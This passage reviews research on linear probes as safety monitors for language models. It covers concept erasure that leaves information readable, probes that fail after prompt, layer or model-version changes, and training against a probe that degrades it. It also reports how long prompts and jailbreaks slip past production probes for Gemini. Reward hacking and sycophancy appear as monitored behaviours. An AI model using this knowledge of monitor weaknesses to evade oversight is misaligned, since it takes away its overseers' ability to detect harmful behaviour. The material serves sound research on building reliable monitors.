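They also erased part of speech at every layer of several language models, working from the first layer to the last because each erasure changes the activations that later layers receive. In LLaMA-7B, this raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while deleting 17 random directions at each layer, the same number as in the part-of-speech erasure, left it at 0.69. This is good evidence that the model uses the erased directions, but the comparison is uneven because 17 random directions hold on average only 0.4% of the variance in a 4,096-dimensional stream, and the part-of-speech directions may hold far more.

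Erasing part-of-speech information from Pythia-12B's activations raised its loss from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 of a predictor that uses only token frequencies. Losing that information alone should not make the model worse than a predictor that ignores context, so the erasure probably also produced activations that later layers could not process normally.

### What a linear erasure leaves behind

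The theorem is about means, and it holds only on the data used to estimate them. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a logistic probe trained on those data after LEACE must output a constant, so its AUROC of 0.5 is not evidence that the erasure works on new data. The paper also shows that a concept can stay linearly readable within subgroups.

Suppose that 80% of deceptive answers and 20% of honest ones are about finance. After erasure, one coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 within each group and these averages:

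| | Honest | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 5 | 2 |
| Other topics | 0 | −3 |

Honest and deceptive answers both average 1 on the coordinate, so the condition for erasure holds. But within either topic, deceptive answers score 3 lower than honest ones, and a probe for that topic alone has an AUROC of 0.98. Even across all answers, the coordinate's AUROC is 0.60, because equal averages do not guarantee equal rankings. He and colleagues found such leaks in real embeddings. In chest X-rays, for example, linear erasure left the presence of a chest tube detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

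Fel and colleagues found that a concept can also survive in the covariance. They trained DINOv2, an image model, to distinguish land birds from water birds. In the 2,066 training images, the background always matched the bird, so the model could classify birds by whether the background showed water. They applied LEACE at layer 9 during training to erase information about the background, then tested how well probes could recover it on new images.

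| Probe at layer 9 | AUROC for the background |
|---|---|
| Original direction | 0.44 |
| Refitted linear probe | 0.59 |
| Nonlinear probe | above 0.98 |

Within two layers, both linear probes could detect the background again. The model still encoded the background at layer 9, but in a different way, which caused the low score there. A nonlinear probe restricted to the top two principal components at that layer still had an AUROC of 0.842.

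For example, suppose two coordinates each have mean 0 and variance 1 in both classes, but their correlation is 0.8 for water backgrounds and −0.8 for land backgrounds. When plotted, the two classes form ellipses with the same centre and opposite tilts.

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.50 |
| x₂ | 0.50 |
| Any weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ | 0.50 |
| x₁ × x₂ | 0.90 |

The product works because the coordinates usually have the same sign for water and opposite signs for land. LEACE removes nothing here because the class means are already equal.

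Later layers can make this information linearly readable again. A ReLU, a nonlinear unit, replaces negative inputs with zero. The outputs of two ReLUs, one with input x₁ + x₂ and the other with input −(x₁ + x₂), add up to |x₁ + x₂|. This sum averages 1.51 for water and 0.50 for land, and a linear probe on it alone has an AUROC of 0.80.

Fel and colleagues tested whether a network can learn to use a nonlinear code for a linearly erased feature, using a small artificial network in a single training run. Right after the first erasure, a nonlinear probe already recovered 98% of the feature's variance. When they repeated the erasure every 10 steps or more often, the network learned to use the nonlinear code. Even right after an erasure, it reached an accuracy of 0.80, above the maximum of 0.652 possible without the feature.

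Removing the nonlinear block above the erasure lowered accuracy to 0.50, because the remaining linear layer could not decode the feature, even though a nonlinear probe could still recover 93% of its variance. Whether information outside the probe's direction affects behaviour therefore depends on what the later layers can compute.

### Accurate probes that do not move the model

A linear probe can predict a concept accurately even when changes along its direction barely affect the model. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, trace this to the way regression assigns weights. They studied probes that predict a number by ordinary least squares, and the same probes with a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights. For n examples and a penalty of strength λ, the weight on each principal component is

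weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n).

Principal components are uncorrelated, so each component's weight can be computed separately. Without a penalty (λ = 0), the weight is the component's covariance with the target divided by the component's variance. A component unrelated to the target still has a small covariance with it by chance in n samples, typically σ_v σ_f/√n, where σ_v and σ_f are the standard deviations of the component and the target. Dividing by σ_v² gives a weight of about σ_f/(σ_v√n), which grows without limit as the component's variance shrinks toward zero.

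For example, take 8,000 examples and a target with a standard deviation of 1:

| Component | Standard deviation | Covariance with target | Weight without penalty | Weight with λ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related to the target | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Unrelated and quiet | 0.01 | 0.00011 | 1.1 | 0.00009 |

Without a penalty, the probe puts more than four times as much weight on the quiet component as on the related one. The quiet component still hardly affects the predictions, because a typical change of 0.01 in it moves the score by only 0.011, while a typical change in the related component moves the score by 0.5. But the weight vector points mostly along the quiet component, so replacing one activation's projection onto that vector with another's would transfer only about 5% of their difference on the related component.

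Emneby and colleagues first tested a small transformer that predicts sequences from a process with three hidden states. The best predictor tracks how likely each state is, so they could calculate the correct output for any set of state probabilities. They edited the activations until the probe's output matched the probabilities they wanted, then compared the network's predictions with the correct ones.

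The second test used Llama-2-7B and 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19". For each pair of people, the researchers replaced the projection of the activation from the first person's prompt with the projection from the second's, then measured how close the predicted decade came to the second person's birth decade. As a reference, both tests also used distributed alignment search, which chooses directions by the effects of such replacements.

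| Test | Direction | Decoding loss | Intervention loss | Variance | Angle to reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | No penalty | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.000000012 | 89.8° |
| Hidden states | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Hidden states | Reference | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Birth year | No penalty | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Birth year | Ridge | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
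| Birth year | Reference | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

The probes without a penalty had the lowest decoding loss and the highest intervention loss in both tests. For birth years, their intervention loss was 13.7, the same as when the activations were left unchanged. The ridge directions nearly matched the reference, although the researchers fitted them only to predict the target and used interventions only to choose λ.

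Ordinary testing on new data would have exposed the problem in Llama. With a fifth of the prompts held out, the loss of the probe without a penalty rose from 0.05 on the training prompts to 0.38 on the held-out ones, while the ridge probe's loss rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. But in the small transformer, the probe without a penalty still predicted held-out sequences about ten times better than the ridge probe, even though it had almost no effect on the output.

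High variance does not show that the model uses a direction. In Llama, the best ridge direction has a variance of 3.8 and puts little weight on the top principal component, whose variance is 25,570. As the ridge penalty λ grows, each weight becomes proportional to its component's covariance with the target, so the probe moves from the filter towards the pattern rather than simply favouring high-variance components. For birth years, an intermediate penalty gave the best intervention result.

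These tests cover only one language model and only regression probes, whereas most monitors use classification probes. Even the best ridge probe left about half of the original intervention loss on birth years. The formula explains why an unpenalized probe can point in a useless direction, but it does not guarantee that adding a penalty will produce a direction the model uses.

### Deleting a confounded direction

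Difference-of-means probes don't put large weights on low-variance directions, but they pick up confounds. Suppose that x₁ controls whether a model refuses a request and x₂ records how formal the request is. Within each class, the two are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. In the training data, harmful requests score on average 1 higher on x₁ and 3 higher on x₂ than harmless ones. The difference-of-means direction is then (1, 3)/√10.

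This direction detects harmful requests with an AUROC of 0.99, and steering far enough along it raises x₁ and causes refusals. But deleting the direction only replaces x₁ with 0.9x₁ − 0.3x₂. If new harmful and harmless requests are equally formal, and so don't differ in x₂, 90% of the gap in x₁ remains and the model refuses almost as reliably as before.

Deleting a direction and measuring the behaviour tests whether the direction is necessary for that behaviour, which detection and steering do not. In Gemma-2, a difference-of-means direction for refusal passed the detection and steering tests, but deleting it raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points. Deleting a new difference-of-means direction, computed after correcting for the largest direction of within-class variation, lowered the rate by 17 points. In some models, however, the uncorrected direction worked better.

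If deleting a direction at one layer leaves the behaviour unchanged, the behaviour can continue without a signal along that direction at that layer. This does not prove that the model does not use the direction, because later layers may rebuild the missing information from other directions.

### How interventions can mislead

An intervention can also change behaviour through a pathway that the model does not normally use, as Makelov and colleagues warned in 2024, according to Emneby and colleagues. Suppose that x₁ tracks a concept but no later layer uses it, while x₂ strongly affects the output but is always 0 on real inputs. If we replace the projection of the activation (−1, 0) onto (1, 1)/√2 with that of another activation, (1, 0), the first activation moves to (0, 1). The output changes because x₂ is now 1, but someone could wrongly conclude that the model uses x₁.

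Emneby and colleagues reduced this risk by copying only projections that occur in real activations, but the example follows the same rule, so some risk remains. The agreement between their ridge probes and the reference is more reassuring, because the ridge probes' training did not reward changes in the output.

The meaning of a direction can also depend on how far an intervention moves along it. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one steering vector that pushed a language model towards a different task at each of four strengths. He also trained two vectors that each steered towards one task, but whose sum steered towards an unrelated third task. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a longer vector should instead express more of the same concept, and a sum should combine the two concepts.

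One objection is that vectors optimised to produce such effects may not resemble anything the model uses on ordinary text. Hewitt replies that averages of activations are also unnatural, and that critics should define naturalness before relying on it. His experiments show that the effect of steering at one strength is a poor guide to its effect at other strengths. They do not rule out that some directions behave linearly. They also test how the model responds to added vectors, not how well a probe reads ordinary activations.

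Gradients measure how the loss responds to very small changes, which avoids the need for large edits. Wang and colleagues measured what share of the gradient fell within the subspaces of 12 concepts while Pythia models were training. In Pythia-1B, from training step 64 onwards, the share exceeded that of the control task in 90% of measurements. For part of speech, the excess peaked early and then declined, while probes continued to read the concept well. Within one model, then, how easily a probe can read a concept and how strongly the loss depends on it can change differently during training. Because a gradient describes only small changes, it can miss the effect of completely deleting a direction.

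### Prediction without use

A monitor only has to predict the concept, not control the model, and a direction that has no effect on the model's output may predict it best. In the small transformer, the probe with almost no effect on the output was more accurate on held-out sequences, so accepting only directions that steer the model would have meant choosing a worse detector for those inputs.

Such a detector works only while it correlates with the concept. The formality-based probe has an AUROC of 0.99 when harmful requests are more formal than harmless ones. If the two become equally formal, its AUROC falls to 0.59, even though x₁ still differs between them and the model can still act on that difference. A probe that reads a direction that causes the behaviour is less likely to fail this way, but the network may produce the same behaviour in another way, which the probe would not detect.

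## Whether a fixed probe survives new inputs, layers and model versions

A fixed probe can fail on new inputs, at a different layer or in a new model version, even if the concept remains easy to detect. Training a second probe on the new activations shows whether the concept has become harder to detect or has only moved away from the old probe's direction.

### New prompts and harder tasks

Adding a few words to a prompt can greatly change the direction that a probe learns for truth. Poulis and colleagues trained one set of probes on bare statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France.", and another on the same statements with "Is the following correct?" before them and "Answer:" after them. The directions of the two probes were almost at right angles for single facts, negated facts and pairs of facts, but were more alike in the last layers for arithmetic and counting.

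Most of the change came from the end of the prompt. When the prompt kept the question but ended with the statement, the direction stayed close to the one for bare statements. Replacing the colon after "Answer" with a full stop made almost no difference. Replacing the question with the nonsense words "Green table running bright" while keeping "Answer:" at the end also changed the direction, though less than the real question did. The probes use only the final token's activation. When that token follows "Answer", its activation probably reflects the coming reply, which isn't necessarily the case at the end of a bare statement.

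Detection sometimes still worked after the direction changed. When probes trained on bare statements scored prompts with the instruction, AUROC for single facts fell sharply at some layers but not at others. It fell a lot for counting probes and less for arithmetic probes. An instruction can also help a probe transfer between tasks. A probe trained on two-step sums transferred weakly to simple facts without an instruction, but averaged an AUROC of 0.96 on them with one. In Gemma-2 models, the improvement appeared mainly for probes trained on counting.

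The early-layer probes were almost perfect on affirmative sentences, so testing on those alone would not have revealed the reversal described earlier on negated sentences.

A probe can fail in a different way when the task gets harder. At layer 25, a probe trained on statements about lists of two cities, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on the five-city lists reached 0.82. The longer lists were harder for any linear probe, but the two-city probe also captured only about a fifth of the available separation (a d′ of 0.25 versus 1.29 under the Gaussian model).

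A model can judge a two-city statement by checking two facts, without counting. The probe may therefore have learned to detect the result of that comparison, which isn't needed to judge longer lists. Consistent with this, the AUROC of probes trained and tested on the same list length dropped when the lists grew from two cities to three, then changed little at four and five. Statements also get longer as tasks get harder, so length could explain part of the failure.

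### Rotation from layer to layer

The direction for a concept also changes from layer to layer in the residual stream. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, measured this for 17 concepts, including deception, sentiment and negation, in 29 models. He computed a difference-of-means direction at every layer, using about 250 sentence pairs per concept. He then divided each model's layers into segments, each with one peak in the separation between the classes, and compared the directions at the first and last layers of each segment.

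Across the 493 combinations of concept and model, the average cosine similarity was 0.285. In 15.4% of them it was below 0.1, so the two directions were nearly at right angles.

Two estimates of the same direction also differ when they come from different sentences. To measure this noise, Henry split the sentence pairs in half and computed a direction from each half at the same layer. In seven models, the two directions had an average similarity of 0.970, so estimation noise can account for only a small part of the rotation. In an eighth, Gemma-2-2B, the similarity was 0.760.

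The 0.970 is probably too high a baseline, because Henry measured it at the layer where the classes separate best, and directions at the start of a segment are noisier. But noise is unlikely to explain a drop to 0.285. The 0.285 average also depends on how the method draws the segments, since directions can rotate more over longer segments. The similarity across the sharpest turn between two neighbouring layers averaged about 0.62, and it depends much less on segment length.

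The Gaussian model gives a rough estimate of how such rotations would affect a probe moved to another layer. Suppose the noise is equally strong in all directions, d′ along the difference of means is 4 at both layers, and the probe points along the difference of means at the first layer. Its d′ at the second layer is then 4 times the cosine similarity between the difference-of-means directions at the two layers.

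| Similarity between the directions | d′ of the old probe | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.970 (noise baseline) | 3.88 | 0.997 |
| 0.62 (sharpest single-layer turn) | 2.48 | 0.960 |
| 0.285 (average over a segment) | 1.14 | 0.790 |
| 0.1 (nearly at right angles) | 0.40 | 0.611 |

This problem arises when someone reuses a direction at another layer, or steers at one layer with a direction from another, but not when a monitor stays at one layer of one model. The loss also varies by task and layer. Poulis and colleagues found that truth probes for simple facts changed sharply in the middle layers but resembled each other in later ones, whereas probes for arithmetic and longer lists stabilized less.

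Henry also tested whether it helps to wait until the direction has stopped turning. He deleted directions from the activations and measured how much class separation remained at the final layer. Deleting the direction just after each segment removed more separation than deleting it at the segment's peak in 341 of the 493 combinations. But it removed more than deleting at other layers of similar depth in only 263, which is no better than chance. The advantage therefore came from using later layers, not from waiting for the rotation to end. The test also favours late deletions because they leave the model fewer layers in which to rebuild the concept.

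### Comparing scores instead of weights

Cosine similarity between two probes is a poor guide to transfer because it gives every direction equal weight, including directions in which the activations hardly vary. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have standard deviations of 1 and 0.01, and two probes have weights (1, 10) and (1, −10). The probes point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.98, but their scores have a correlation of 0.98 because the second coordinate varies too little to affect either score much.

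Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, use a measure that takes the data into account. For two probes u and v, it is

similarity(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv),

where Σ is the covariance of all the activations in the new dataset, with both classes pooled. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on that dataset. To predict how well an old probe will work on new data, Ying and colleagues compare it with a reference probe trained on the new data.

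The test used ten datasets about truthfulness and layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B. In a linear fit, the weighted similarity explained 98% of the variation in the old probes' AUROC on new data (R² = 0.98), compared with 44% for ordinary cosine similarity.

| Data and model | R², weighted similarity | R², ordinary cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.980 | 0.441 |
| Truthfulness, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.935 | 0.530 |
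| Truthfulness, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.994 | 0.656 |
| Gender classification, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.976 | 0.723 |
| General language tasks, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.936 | 0.057 |

The Gaussian model explains the straight line. If the reference probe separates the new classes almost perfectly, its score is practically the class label. The similarity is then the correlation between the old probe's score and the label. With balanced classes, the gap between class means adds d′²/4 to the score's variance, in units of the within-class variance, so this correlation is

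similarity = (d′/2) / √(1 + d′²/4) = d′ / √(4 + d′²).

AUROC is Φ(d′/√2), as before. Both quantities rise steeply near d′ = 0 and flatten similarly as d′ grows, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line. Its slope near the centre is 1/√π, or about 0.56.

| d′ of the old probe on new data | Similarity | AUROC | 0.5 + 0.56 × similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.638 | 0.64 |
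| 1 | 0.45 | 0.760 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.921 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.983 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.998 | 1.00 |

The line is least informative at the top, where small differences in AUROC can hide large differences in detection at a strict threshold.

Ying and colleagues identify four conditions under which the relation weakens. If Σ is the within-class covariance instead of the total, R² on the truthfulness data falls from 0.98 to 0.83. If the reference is a difference-of-means probe, R² falls to 0.79, because that probe can be far from the best one. In simulations where even the best probe had a d′ of 2 or less, each task had a line with a different slope, and a single line through all tasks had an R² of 0.67. The slope also changes with class proportions, and mixing different proportions reduced R² to 0.84.

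The last condition matters for monitors of rare events. If one input in a thousand has the concept, a probe with a d′ of 3 still has an AUROC of 0.98, but its similarity to a perfect reference is only about 0.09, because most of the variation in its score comes from differences among inputs without the concept. An operator would therefore have to compute the similarity on a balanced sample or correct for the proportion of inputs that have the concept.

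The method also needs labelled examples of the new data to train the reference probe, and an operator who has them can measure the old probe's AUROC directly. The weighted similarity is more useful as a replacement for cosine similarity when comparing many probes.

### Training for several contexts

Labels for the context of each training example, such as the style of prompt or the group of people a sentence mentions, can help a probe transfer. In *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026) train one direction shared by all contexts and an additional direction for each context, whereas the earlier deception experiment left out misleading components.

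Their method, Context-Aided Representation Extraction (CARE), gives an activation x from context c the score

w₀·x + r_c·x + b,

where w₀ is the shared direction, r_c is the direction for that context and b is a constant. Both directions have length one, and r_c is at right angles to w₀. The method fits them together, with a second loss term that rewards each r_c for predicting the concept on its own. An optional penalty discourages w₀ from performing much better in some contexts than in others. After training, a monitor can use the full score when it knows the context, or w₀ alone when it does not.

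Karlekar and colleagues tested CARE with training sets in which context nearly determined the label. In the task of detecting harmful requests, 95% of the harmful training prompts used jailbreak techniques such as role-play, and 95% of the harmless ones were direct questions. A probe that detected only the prompt's style would be right about 95% of the time on the training data, 50% on balanced data and 5% on data with the correlation reversed. The table gives accuracy for this task and for distinguishing singular from plural subjects, where the context was whether the sentence had a relative clause.

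| Task and model | Probe | As in training | Balanced | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, Gemma-2B | Logistic regression | 94.5% | 70.8% | 46.5% |
| | CARE, shared direction | 91.0% | 86.8% | 81.5% |
| | CARE, full score | 96.7% | 70.4% | 43.4% |
| Singular or plural, Ministral-3B | Logistic regression | 92.9% | 50.5% | 7.2% |
| | CARE, shared direction | 99.0% | 89.7% | 79.4% |
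| | CARE, full score | 93.3% | 50.0% | 6.1% |

In these two cases, the shared direction captured much more about the concept than logistic regression. The full score did no better than logistic regression once the correlation changed, and in Ministral-3B it apparently detected little except the context. For grammatical number in GPT-2, however, the full score was slightly better than the shared direction.

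CARE had the most accurate probe in 28 of 30 settings across tasks, models and test sets. That count uses the better of CARE's two scores in each setting, and an operator could not always tell beforehand which would be better. A probe can also beat the alternatives and still be too inaccurate to use as a monitor. For harmful requests in Qwen2.5-7B, when the correlation reversed, the shared direction had 44.5% accuracy at layer 10 and logistic regression had 33.6%, both worse than guessing.

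Results on new contexts were more modest. CARE's shared direction was the best probe for toxic statements in 11 of 15 tests on groups of people absent from training. On 400 prompts from WildGuard, a separate safety dataset, the shared direction for harmful requests in Gemma-2B classified 79.7% correctly, compared with 66.5% for the best other method. Under the Gaussian model with balanced classes, the shared direction would catch about 25% of harmful prompts at a false positive rate of 1%, and the other method would catch about 7%.

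### New versions of the model

When a company updates a model, a fixed probe may still rank inputs correctly while its threshold stops working. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied probes that flag harmful prompts. They trained each probe on 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and chose a threshold that flagged 1% of benign prompts. They then applied the same probe and threshold to a newer version of the model.

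They tested 16 updates of public models with up to nine billion parameters, two of them on two datasets, for 18 cases in all. The false positive rate at least doubled in ten cases, fell by at least half in one, and changed less in the other seven. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. The table shows six cases, with false positive ratios averaged over 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts.

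| Update | False positive rate, after ÷ before | True positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to first fine-tuned version | 5.9 | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
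| OLMo-2-7B, first to second fine-tuned version | 1.05 | 82.9% → 83.7% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, which means about 151,000 false alarms instead of 10,000 for a million harmless requests a day. The last case is more dangerous because the monitor's detection rate halved while it raised fewer false alarms, and an operator might take the drop in alarms as a sign of good performance.

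A shift in the scores can cause both failures. If benign scores are Gaussian, a threshold set for a 1% false positive rate lies 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. If every benign score then rises by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold is only 1.03 standard deviations above the new mean, and 15% of benign prompts exceed it. AUROC does not change if the scores of harmful prompts rise by the same amount.

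The spread of the scores can change too. Shire and Kim predicted the new false positive rate from the changes in the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores. They tested these predictions on the second half of their updates at several layers, for a total of 63 cases. The predictions were within a factor of 1.5 of the measured change in 90.5% of cases, compared with 73.0% when they used only the change in the mean. In the 22 cases where the rate had clearly moved, 77.3% of predictions were this close using both changes, and 40.9% using only the mean.

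A change to the model shifts a fixed linear probe's scores only if it moves activations along the probe's direction. Shire and Kim showed this by fine-tuning Mistral-7B on either general instructions or conversations about safety. After 25 training steps on the safety data, the average activation for benign prompts had moved about 51 units, with each coordinate scaled by its own standard deviation. This movement was almost at right angles to the probe's direction (cosine 0.04), but it still included a shift of about 2.1 along it. With general instructions, the average activation moved 29 units, almost none of it along the probe's direction. At the worst layer, the false positive rate rose to about 21 times its target after the safety training, compared with 1.6 times after the general training. These results come from a single training run on each dataset.

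Measures of how much the whole representation has changed can therefore miss the problem. Between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, a standard measure of activation similarity was at least 0.993 at every layer, yet the probe's false positive rate tripled.

Resetting the threshold returned the false positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine cases where Shire and Kim report this test. They passed 1,000 stored benign prompts through the updated model and chose a new threshold from their scores, without changing the probe's weights. The reset needs no new labels, but the stored prompts must resemble the benign prompts that the monitor will receive.

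Resetting the threshold does not restore detection lost in the update. For Mistral-7B, the true positive rate was 39.6% before the update and 35.1% after the reset. Mapping the new activations back towards the old ones was less reliable than resetting the threshold. It preserved AUROC, but one version left the false positive rate off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in every case.

The same stored prompts can also be used to detect when a threshold no longer gives the same false positive rate. Shire and Kim estimated the new rate from the mean and standard deviation of the prompts' scores. Across 156 combinations of update and layer, this check flagged 92% of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved, and 10% of the rest. A check based on drops in AUROC flagged only 2% of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved.

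Eight of the ten large increases came from the first group of nine cases, which were mostly updates from a base model to an instruction-tuned one. In the second group, most updates were between models that were already instruction-tuned, and only three of nine rates changed that much. But the two groups also used different prompt formats, so the kind of update may not explain the difference.

Fine-tuning a model can also make a probe rank inputs less accurately, which a new threshold cannot fix. Shire and Kim cite work by Bakker and Louizos in which fine-tuning on refusals lowered the AUROC of ordinary probes by 5 to 10 points on average across layers.

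### Reusing or replacing the monitor

Fel and colleagues distinguish five levels of monitoring after further training, according to how much of the original monitor an operator has to replace.

| Level | Monitor | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original linear probe | Direction, type of probe, layer and model |
| 2 | A new linear probe | Type of probe, layer and model |
| 3 | A new nonlinear probe | Layer and model |
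| 4 | A probe at another layer | Model |
| 5 | A separate model that reads the input or output | Nothing |

If level 1 fails but level 2 succeeds, the concept is still linearly readable, but no longer along the original direction. In the DINOv2 experiment described earlier, levels 1 and 2, the linear ones, did poorly at the edited layer, and only level 3 worked well. Level 5 can detect the behaviour from the text, but this does not show that the behaviour can still be detected from the original model's activations.

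Training a model against a probe can make that probe's readings unreliable. Fel and colleagues tested this in language models, using several training methods, for three concepts: sycophancy (giving in when a user disputes an answer), reward hacking (opening a forbidden file that contains the solution to a puzzle), and harmful answers.

| Concept and model | Measure | Original probe, before | Original probe, after | Refitted linear probe |
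|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, OLMo-3-7B | AUROC | 0.981 | 0.931 | about 1.0 |
| Reward hacking, Qwen3.5-9B | Balanced accuracy | 0.98 | 0.57–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmful answers, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B | AUROC | 0.87 | 0.58–0.86 | 0.84–0.86 |

Refitting the probe recovered nearly all the lost performance, even where the original probe had fallen close to guessing. But refitting requires labelled activations from the updated model, and an operator who has no reason to suspect a failure may not collect them. The tests for reward hacking and harmful answers also used a fixed set of texts that the trained models had not written, so they measure only changes in how the model represents the same text. In use, a monitor would also have to classify new kinds of text from the updated model.

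The harmfulness experiment, which used one run per setting, continued for longer in Mistral-7B. After 400 updates, the original probe's AUROC was 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. Refitted linear probes still reached 0.83–0.87 at every layer tested. Nonlinear probes added only 0.02–0.04, about the same as in a model trained without any penalty on harmful answers. Moving the original monitor to another layer would not have reliably solved the problem, because the old probes had lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards.

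In another run, the difference-of-means direction for harmfulness turned by about 50 degrees, but the original probe's AUROC fell only from 0.87 to 0.84. A fixed probe can stay accurate after such a rotation if the class means move apart mainly at right angles to its weights. Suppose the probe reads only the first of two coordinates, and the noise along it has a standard deviation of 1. If the gap between the class means changes from (2, 0) to (2, 2.4), it turns by 50 degrees, but the classes are still 2 apart along the probe and its AUROC is still 0.92. A refitted probe could also use the second coordinate and might do better. Because the angle alone doesn't determine how well the old probe works, checking the probe requires labelled examples from the new model.

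## What probes used as monitors have achieved

Google uses probes to detect misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini, and Anthropic has monitored its production traffic with a system whose first stage is a linear probe. A linear probe scores one token at a time, but an operator needs a single decision about a prompt or conversation that may be a million tokens long. Both monitors face this problem, which most laboratory studies avoid.

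### From token scores to one decision

The simplest solution is to average the scores of all the tokens. This gives the same result as scoring the average activation, because

(w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ)/n = w·(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)/n.

Averaging a probe's scores over all tokens can hide a short harmful passage in a long prompt. Suppose a probe scores harmful tokens 5 and all other tokens −1, and raises an alarm when the average is above 0. If 100 of a prompt's 200 tokens are harmful, the average is 2. If the prompt has a million tokens and the same 100 are harmful, the average is −0.9994, almost the same as for a harmless prompt, and the probe raises no alarm.

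Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, addressed this at Anthropic in 2025 with an exponential moving average. After each token, the monitor updates a running value,

new value = 0.5 × token's score + 0.5 × old value,

and the highest value anywhere in the prompt becomes the prompt's score. The latest four tokens carry 94% of the weight, so a short harmful passage can raise an alarm however long the rest of the prompt is.

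Taking a maximum has the opposite weakness, because false alarms become more likely as the prompt gets longer. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of pushing the score over the threshold, a 1,000-token prompt would cause a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and a million-token prompt would cause one 63% of the time.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, compared these methods with attention probes, which learn how much each token should count. An attention probe has one or more heads, each with two vectors, q and v. For token activations y₁, y₂ and so on, a head's output is the weighted average

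Σ exp(q·yⱼ)(v·yⱼ) / Σ exp(q·yⱼ).

The vector v determines each token's score, and q determines its weight. If q·y is 10 higher for harmful tokens than for others, each harmful token counts about 22,000 times as much, and 100 of them supply 69% of the weight in a million-token prompt. With a difference of 5, they supply only 1.5%. An attention probe can therefore work well on short prompts and still miss a harmful passage in a very long one.

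Kramár and colleagues designed two alternatives. MultiMax takes the highest v·y for each head and adds these values across heads. The other computes the attention-weighted average within every window of 10 tokens and takes the highest result. It builds on a 2025 probe by McKenzie and colleagues that was trained to detect high-stakes interactions and scored each text by its highest average over a fixed-length window.

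Some of these additions let the monitor read more of each activation, while others only combine readings of the same direction.

| Addition | What the monitor reads |
|---|---|
| Average, moving average or maximum of linear scores | The same direction at every token |
| Attention head | Two directions at every token |
| Small MLP before pooling | Up to one direction per unit in its first layer, combined nonlinearly |
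| Activations from several layers | One direction in each layer |
| A question added after the prompt | One direction, in an activation that also reflects the question |
| A language model as second stage | The text itself |

In the Gemini study, the attention and MultiMax probes first apply a small MLP to each activation, so they can use many directions. In Anthropic's 2025 study, Cunningham and colleagues added a question after the text, asking whether it contained harmful biological information, then probed the last token. The question changes what the model computes, so the activation may contain information about harm that it would otherwise lack.

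A probe on the features of a sparse autoencoder can also use many directions, but Cunningham and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which plain linear probes were hard to beat. The autoencoders were more useful for finding spurious correlations in the training data.

### Detecting cyberattack requests to Gemini

Kramár and colleagues trained probes on a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Many harmless requests, such as a question about how a past breach worked, resemble these. The training data contained short prompts and multi-turn conversations, but no long prompts. To make long test prompts, they inserted requests into code from public repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

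The table gives false positive rates on two kinds of harmless prompt and the share of attacks missed on three kinds of harmful prompt. The known jailbreaks are published techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. The last column covers attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as narratives.

| Monitor | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed, long prompts | Missed, known jailbreaks | Missed, narratives |
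|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 1.1% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Linear, moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 14.2% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| MultiMax | 0.3% | 7.8% | 0.4% | 5.2% | 44.8% |
| Attention in windows | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
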